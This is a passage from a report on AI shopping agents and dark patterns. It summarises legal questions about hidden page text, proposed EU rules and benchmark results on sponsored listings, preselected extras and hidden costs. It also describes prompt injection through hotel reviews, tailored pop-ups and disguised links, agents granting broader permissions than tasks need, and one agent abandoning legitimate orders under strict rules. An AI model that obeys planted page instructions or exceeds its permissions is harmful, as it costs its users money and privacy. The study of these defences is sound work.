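Criminal law could also apply. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a machine, with or without human involvement. If the hidden text falsely listed the refundable rooms as sold out, a prosecutor would not need to prove that a human was deceived. A bare command to pick the more expensive room is harder to prosecute because it contains no claim that could be false. In the United States, the CFAA prohibits knowingly sending a command that intentionally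 damages a computer without authorization, and damage includes impairing a program's integrity. Courts have not yet tested whether a planted instruction does that.

Hidden text is often legitimate, however. Websites use it to describe pictures to blind visitors who use screen readers, and businesses publish prices in coded fields for search engines. A rule against all hidden text would harm blind customers. A better rule would prohibit a business from showing software something that contradicts what it shows people, or from planting instructions that work against the software's user.

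### Proposals for new rules

Most of Bartholomew and Becher's proposals in The Regulatory Review concern the agent and its provider. They want standard labels, like those for nutrition, that show which sources an agent consults, how it weighs its recommendations and whether it favours affiliated sellers. Independent auditors would check the labels. Customers could move their preferences and purchase history to a competing agent, and could switch off automation for buying decisions with personal or political meaning, such as choosing a gift or joining a boycott. Any new law would expire after a set period unless legislators renewed it.

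The labels would help Ana detect an agent that takes commissions from hotels, but they wouldn't protect an honest agent from a hotel that misleads it. There also needs to be a rule on what businesses may show to agents.

The EU's next opportunity to write such a rule is the Digital Fairness Act. As of August 2026, the European Commission had not proposed it but planned to do so in the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament's summary of the plan, *Digital Fairness Act*, lists dark patterns, influencer marketing, addictive design and unfair personalisation among the Act's targets, but doesn't mention AI agents. In the Commission's consultation, consumer groups asked for stricter rules, while platforms such as TikTok saw little need for them.

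Busch and colleagues, whose report received support or input from TikTok, Apple and Temu, among others, recommend giving subscribers an easy way to cancel. They also recommend that the Act take into account the responsibilities of every company involved in a subscription, including those that supply tools for managing it. That could include a provider whose agent cancels memberships for its users. After the Commission publishes a proposal, Parliament and the Council must still agree on it, so for some years European courts will have to apply the existing directives to whatever a hotel shows Ana's agent.

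## Experiments that test agents with dark patterns

Dark patterns exploit human habits, such as clicking the biggest button or leaving a ticked box alone. Since 2025, researchers have tested many of the same designs on AI agents. Preselected extras mislead agents at least as often as they mislead people, and a sponsored listing can steer even a recent agent away from the best product. Newer models resist better, especially when software checks the order before the agent pays. Nearly all the evidence comes from mock shops or altered pages, so it shows what a misleading page could do to Ana's booking but doesn't measure how often businesses use such pages against agents.

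### Sponsored listings and search order

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most thorough tests of recent models. It uses nine mock marketplaces, including a lodging site, and 52 shopping tasks with about 70 products each. Each task had one best product, which met all the customer's requirements and beat the others on every stated preference.

Agents shopped in two versions of each marketplace, with identical products and prices. One version added eight sales techniques, such as sponsored listings and low-stock notices, to promote randomly chosen products, but never the best one. All the information was true, and the agent could find it before paying.

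The agents ran on five models: GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.5 and Grok-4.3. They bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts without the sales techniques and in 17.3% with them. GPT-5.6 Sol, run on a setting that limits how much it reasons before acting, did best, but its rate still fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. A close second choice counted as a failure, so these figures don't show how much worse off the customer would have been.

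The researchers then tried each technique separately on GPT-5.6 Sol in the mock general store. The model had bought the best product in all 60 attempts when the store used none of the techniques.

| Sales technique | Attempts that ended in the best purchase (of 60) |
|---|---|
| Sponsored listings | 38 |
| Search order that favours other products | 45 |
| Costs that appear late | 50 |
| Preselected extras and bundles | 54 |
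| Discount labels and reference prices | 56 |
| Extra steps to reach or correct a choice | 57 |
| Badges and prominent ratings | 58 |
| Low-stock and popularity notices | 59 |
| All eight together | 31 |

Sponsored listings caused most of the harm. In another test, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product from its normal position to a sponsored slot. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 attempts but never bought it. After the move, they bought it in 48. The new position therefore changed how they judged the product, not just whether they saw it.

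The effect was even stronger in a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, now reasoning at length, found the best product in 90.0% of attempts without the sales techniques. With them, it stopped on the first page and failed in all 50 attempts. A booking site with thousands of rooms could steer Ana's agent in the same way while quoting every price honestly.

Sellers can also influence an agent through their wording. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) treats persuasive wording as a hidden discount. For example, if a phrase makes agents choose a room as often as a $10 price cut would, it is worth $10 to the hotel. The paper also puts a price on being listed first, which the platform controls. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) introduces a mock shop that researchers can vary at random to find out what causes an agent's choice.

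### Preselected options

*Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether page design leads agents to grant a website more access than a task requires. The study ran GPT-6 Luna and two versions of Qwen on 770 test cases, covering tasks such as sharing a photo, editing a file or checking out. It did not include a human comparison.

On a neutral page, GPT-6 Luna chose the right permission in 88% of single-permission cases. When the page both highlighted and preselected a broader permission, its accuracy fell to 40%, and the two Qwen models chose correctly in only 26% and 12% of cases. All three models still completed at least 98% of the tasks, so a customer who checked only whether the job was done would have missed the permission errors. Preselection was more harmful than highlighting. GPT-6 Luna chose correctly in 64% of cases when the page only highlighted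 the broader permission, but in 46% when the page preselected it.

Wang and colleagues studied permissions rather than purchases, but a preselected hotel breakfast works in much the same way, because the agent accepts it by doing nothing. Preselection can also help the customer, since GPT-6 Luna always chose correctly when the page preselected the narrowest sufficient permission. A hotel that leaves its extras unticked therefore helps guests whether or not they use agents.

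In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) compared agents with people on 55 live websites, including shops, restaurants and travel companies. Their browser extension inserted dark patterns into the pages as they loaded. They wrote 313 tasks and tested five agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. They also recruited 29 people for what they described as a simulated shopping experiment, and 25 believed the dark patterns were part of the websites.

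People avoided the dark patterns in 67.5% of cases and the agents in 62.4% to 68.3%, with no statistically significant difference overall. Both did much worse with preselected options, which people declined 44.1% of the time, the GPT-5 agent 36.7% and the Gemini agent 13.3%. The participants were young, well educated and used to shopping online, so agents might compare more favorably against the general public.

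### What a preselected breakfast would cost

Suppose 1,000 customers like Ana each send an agent to book a room. None of them wants breakfast, but the hotel has preselected one at $15. If their agents perform like the GPT-5 agent in Guo and colleagues' experiment, 63.3% of the customers will pay for it:

1,000 × 0.633 × $15 = $9,495

That is about $9.50 per booking. If the customers booked for themselves and did as well as the human participants, 55.9% would pay, at a total cost of $8,385. Using an agent would cost them an extra $1,110, or $1.11 each. With the Gemini agent, the total would rise to $13,005.

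These estimates are rough because the GPT-5 rate is based on only about 30 tasks. Statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of roughly $6,900 to $12,100. Still, most of the loss comes from the preselected box, and only a small part comes from using an agent instead of booking in person. The hotel would also keep less than the full amount once some guests demanded refunds.

### Hidden costs and wrong totals

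Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, tested cruder tricks in a mock online shop. They ran 45 tasks with seven kinds of deception on five models: GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-Plus. The study had no human participants. In one test, the page added an unrequested item, such as a donation, to the cart. In another, it showed a total 20% higher than the correct one.

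The agents first received only a one-line warning that websites might not be trustworthy. Whenever an agent reached the manipulated cart or total, it went ahead with the purchase. Shi and colleagues then gave the agents detailed rules, including an instruction to check the cart and the total before paying. With these rules, the agents accepted unrequested items in 11% to 27% of cases, but they still missed the wrong total in 75% to 100%. GPT-5.1 never noticed a 20% overcharge but did much better when the total was one and a half times or twice the correct amount, so a dishonest seller would do best to overcharge by a small amount.

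Few established businesses would risk charging a total that doesn't add up. Revealing the full price late is more common, and it also works on agents. When Li and colleagues used only this technique, GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model than Sol, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 attempts, and each time it was the one whose full price appeared late.

Agents could have an advantage over people here. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests how ready merchants are for agents, cites field experiments in which people bought more when fees were shown late. People also tend to keep a choice they made on a low base price. A customer can give an agent a fixed budget and tell it to stop if it can't establish the total. This would protect Ana if her $195 room cost more than $200 after tax. If the total was within $200 but the page didn't state the tax, the hotel would lose the sale, so it also has a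 reason to show the full amount early.

### False urgency and popularity

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found that dark patterns succeeded much more often against agents than against people. It tested six agents, running on models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and recruited 200 people for comparison. There were 600 tasks on generated web pages and 100 on saved copies of real ones. On the generated pages, the dark patterns succeeded in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts against agents and 31.0% against people. On the real pages, they succeeded in 55.0% to 71.4% of attempts against agents and 33.4% against people.

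The results on the generated pages varied by design:

| Dark pattern | Succeeded against agents | Succeeded against people |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, such as a difficult cancellation | 86–100% | 44% |
| Claims of popularity | 60–94% | 18% |
| False urgency | 50–88% | 23% |
| Hidden costs and added items | 50–86% | 55% |
| Unnecessary steps, such as creating an account | 46–72% | 34% |
| Misleading buttons and wording | 47–66% | 23% |

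Hidden costs and added items misled people more than any other design, and people did slightly worse on them than the best agent.

Guo and colleagues got a very different result for popularity claims, which both people and agents avoided more than 90% of the time. Different tasks may explain the gap. Guo and colleagues paired such claims with offers like a free trial, which an agent could decline without affecting its task. Cuvin and colleagues also asked agents to choose the "best" product, and a popularity claim can seem relevant to that choice.

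Agents can refuse an obvious sales pitch. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where agents run a simulated shop, one supplier refuses all orders until the agent pays a membership fee, and almost no model paid. Urgency may also work less well on newer models, since low-stock and popularity notices turned GPT-5.6 Sol away from only one of its 60 best purchases. But that model had exact criteria. If Ana asked for "somewhere nice", a notice that 40 people were looking at a room might still influence her agent.

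How an agent reads a page also affects how well it avoids dark patterns. Guo and colleagues found that agents that read the page's code dismissed at least 93% of pop-up advertisements, compared with 86% for people and 66% for agents that saw only screenshots. One likely reason is that a faint close button is easier to find in the code. Screenshots were more useful for spotting advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons. Agents that relied on screenshots avoided 84% of these, while people avoided 60%. The samples were too small to show statistically significant differences for any one design.

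### Whether more capable models do better

Early studies suggested that more capable agents were easier to mislead. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on four mock websites, without comparing them with humans. They combined 32 tasks with 14 dark patterns to make 88 test scenarios and ran each one three times with GPT-4o. They also tested three of the agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

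A single dark pattern succeeded against agents 41% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern. Skyvern was also among the best at completing tasks. The weaker agents had low rates mostly because they often got stuck or gave up before reaching the dark pattern. Adding more dark patterns to a page made some agents fall for designs they had avoided when each appeared alone.

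Cuvin and colleagues found a similar trend among four sizes of one Qwen model. Dark patterns succeeded against the smallest in 38.5% of attempts and against the largest in 73.7%. But the smallest completed only 11.7% of its tasks, so in at least about half of its attempts it neither finished the task nor was misled by the dark pattern. The largest may have been misled more often because it got further through its tasks.

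More reasoning sometimes did harm. When the researchers limited how much Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason, it dismissed an urgent pop-up for an air fryer as marketing and bought a different air fryer. With a much larger reasoning allowance, it also closed the pop-up, but later took the urgency as a sign that the advertised air fryer might be good and bought it.

The 2026 results suggest the opposite. In Li and colleagues' small mock store with all eight sales techniques, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product. With limited reasoning, GPT-5.5 bought it in 11.7% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51.7%. With more reasoning, Sol reached 90.0%. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents on platforms with interests of their own, also found larger models more faithful to their users. The best reading is that capability helps once an agent can reliably do the task but doesn't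 make the agent safe, since Sol scored zero in the large store even with the reasoning setting that earned it 90.0% in the small one.

### Prompt injection by sellers

*SovereignPA-Bench* cites many demonstrations of prompt injection through web content, including one that used shopping reviews. A guest or competitor could therefore plant instructions on a hotel's website by posting a review. Hotels should check reviews for text addressed to software, as well as for fakes.

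Two of Shi and colleagues' tests come close to prompt injection. In the first, a separate AI wrote a pop-up message tailored to the customer's task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked on it every time with the one-line warning and 89% of the time with the detailed rules. GPT-5.1 clicked on it 2% of the time with the warning and never with the rules. In the second test, the researchers changed the address behind a link. The change was invisible on the screen, but the agents could have found it in the page's code. Even with the detailed rules, the agents followed the link at least 84% of the time.

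Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents deal directly with businesses' agents, so researchers can study manipulation on both sides. It is much less clear how often real sellers attempt prompt injection. Ersoy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such attacks had rarely been documented outside experiments.

### Warnings, automatic checks and human confirmation

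Warnings help more when they are specific, but they don't reliably protect customers. Ersoy and colleagues tested warnings with three levels of detail in two scenarios. Agents that were told which dark pattern to expect and how to avoid it still fell for it 43% of the time. Strict rules can also stop legitimate purchases. In Shi and colleagues' test with unrequested items, the detailed rules reduced GPT-5.1's completed purchases from 53% to 9%, apparently because it usually abandoned the order instead of removing the item.

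Separate checks work better than instructions alone. Cuvin and colleagues reduced the success of dark patterns by an average of 12% by describing them in the agent's instructions, and by 28.6% by having a second model point them out. Li and colleagues wrote software that records the customer's requirements before the agent starts to browse and gives the agent a tool to check, before it buys, whether its search was complete and whether any facts were missing. With this software, GPT-5.6 Terra made the best purchase 66.7% of the time, up from 11.7%. The same advice given only as instructions raised the rate to 30.0%. The agent took 2.6 times as long with the software, but Ana would hardly notice the delay on a hotel booking.

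Wang and colleagues tested a check that ignores the page's design. The agent lists the available options as plain text, and a second copy of the model chooses among them without seeing the page. If the two disagree, both reconsider. On pages that highlighted and preselected an overly broad permission, the check raised the rate of correct choices to at least 96% for all three models. GPT-6 Luna did almost as well by checking its own work, but the Qwen models did not. The check was much less reliable for the smaller Qwen model when a task required two permissions at once. On the same kind of page, that model never finished such a task with both permissions correct.

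In Li and colleagues' tests, a smaller Qwen model that customers could run themselves reached only 4.2% with the checking software and 22.9% after extra training. A customer who runs free software on her own laptop may therefore get less protection than one who uses a large company's agent.

Asking Ana to confirm the booking will help only if she notices what is wrong with it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that human oversight can create new problems, because people focus too narrowly on part of the task and have more to keep track of. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more than half of the preselected options. If the agent just shows Ana the hotel's page, she may overlook the breakfast too. A short message that lists the room at $195, breakfast at $15 and a total of $210 should work better.

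The customer also shouldn't have to approve every routine step. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a controller that compares her stated concern with the product information. If the evidence doesn't justify buying, the most the agent can do is ask her to confirm. The agent could book a refundable room within her budget without asking, but it would need her approval for an unexplained charge.

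### Mock shops and missing field data

Mock shops let researchers change one design and keep everything else the same, but they can exaggerate the danger. Li and colleagues describe their test with all eight sales techniques as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents fail on real platforms. Cuvin and colleagues generated pages with a system that could use an agent's results to make the dark patterns harder to avoid, though they limited it to one round. They found similar results on saved copies of real pages, which is reassuring evidence that the generated pages didn't greatly exaggerate the danger. Guo and colleagues came closest to ordinary shopping by using live websites, but they inserted the dark patterns themselves.

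Most of the direct comparisons with people also involve older models, from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest that some of those findings are already out of date. None of the six main experiments tested Muse, the busiest agent in Forter's count, so they can't show whether its purchase reviewer, Sentinel, would catch an unwanted purchase such as breakfast.

Field evidence suggests that agents will encounter dark patterns. Ersoy and colleagues cite a 2024 review by the FTC and international consumer protection networks, which found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps it examined. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) covers the steps a person must take to see what information 100 data brokers (companies that trade in personal information) hold about her. Unnecessary steps, conflicting information and other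 barriers were common. An agent making a privacy request for Ana would face the same obstacles, though the brokers presumably designed them for people.

None of these studies measures whether businesses treat agents differently from people. Researchers could test this by opening the same hotel page at the same moment as an ordinary visitor and as an agent that identifies itself, then comparing the prices and preselected boxes. Agent providers could also count how often their customers cancel an extra or dispute a charge after a booking, and publish the results for each website.
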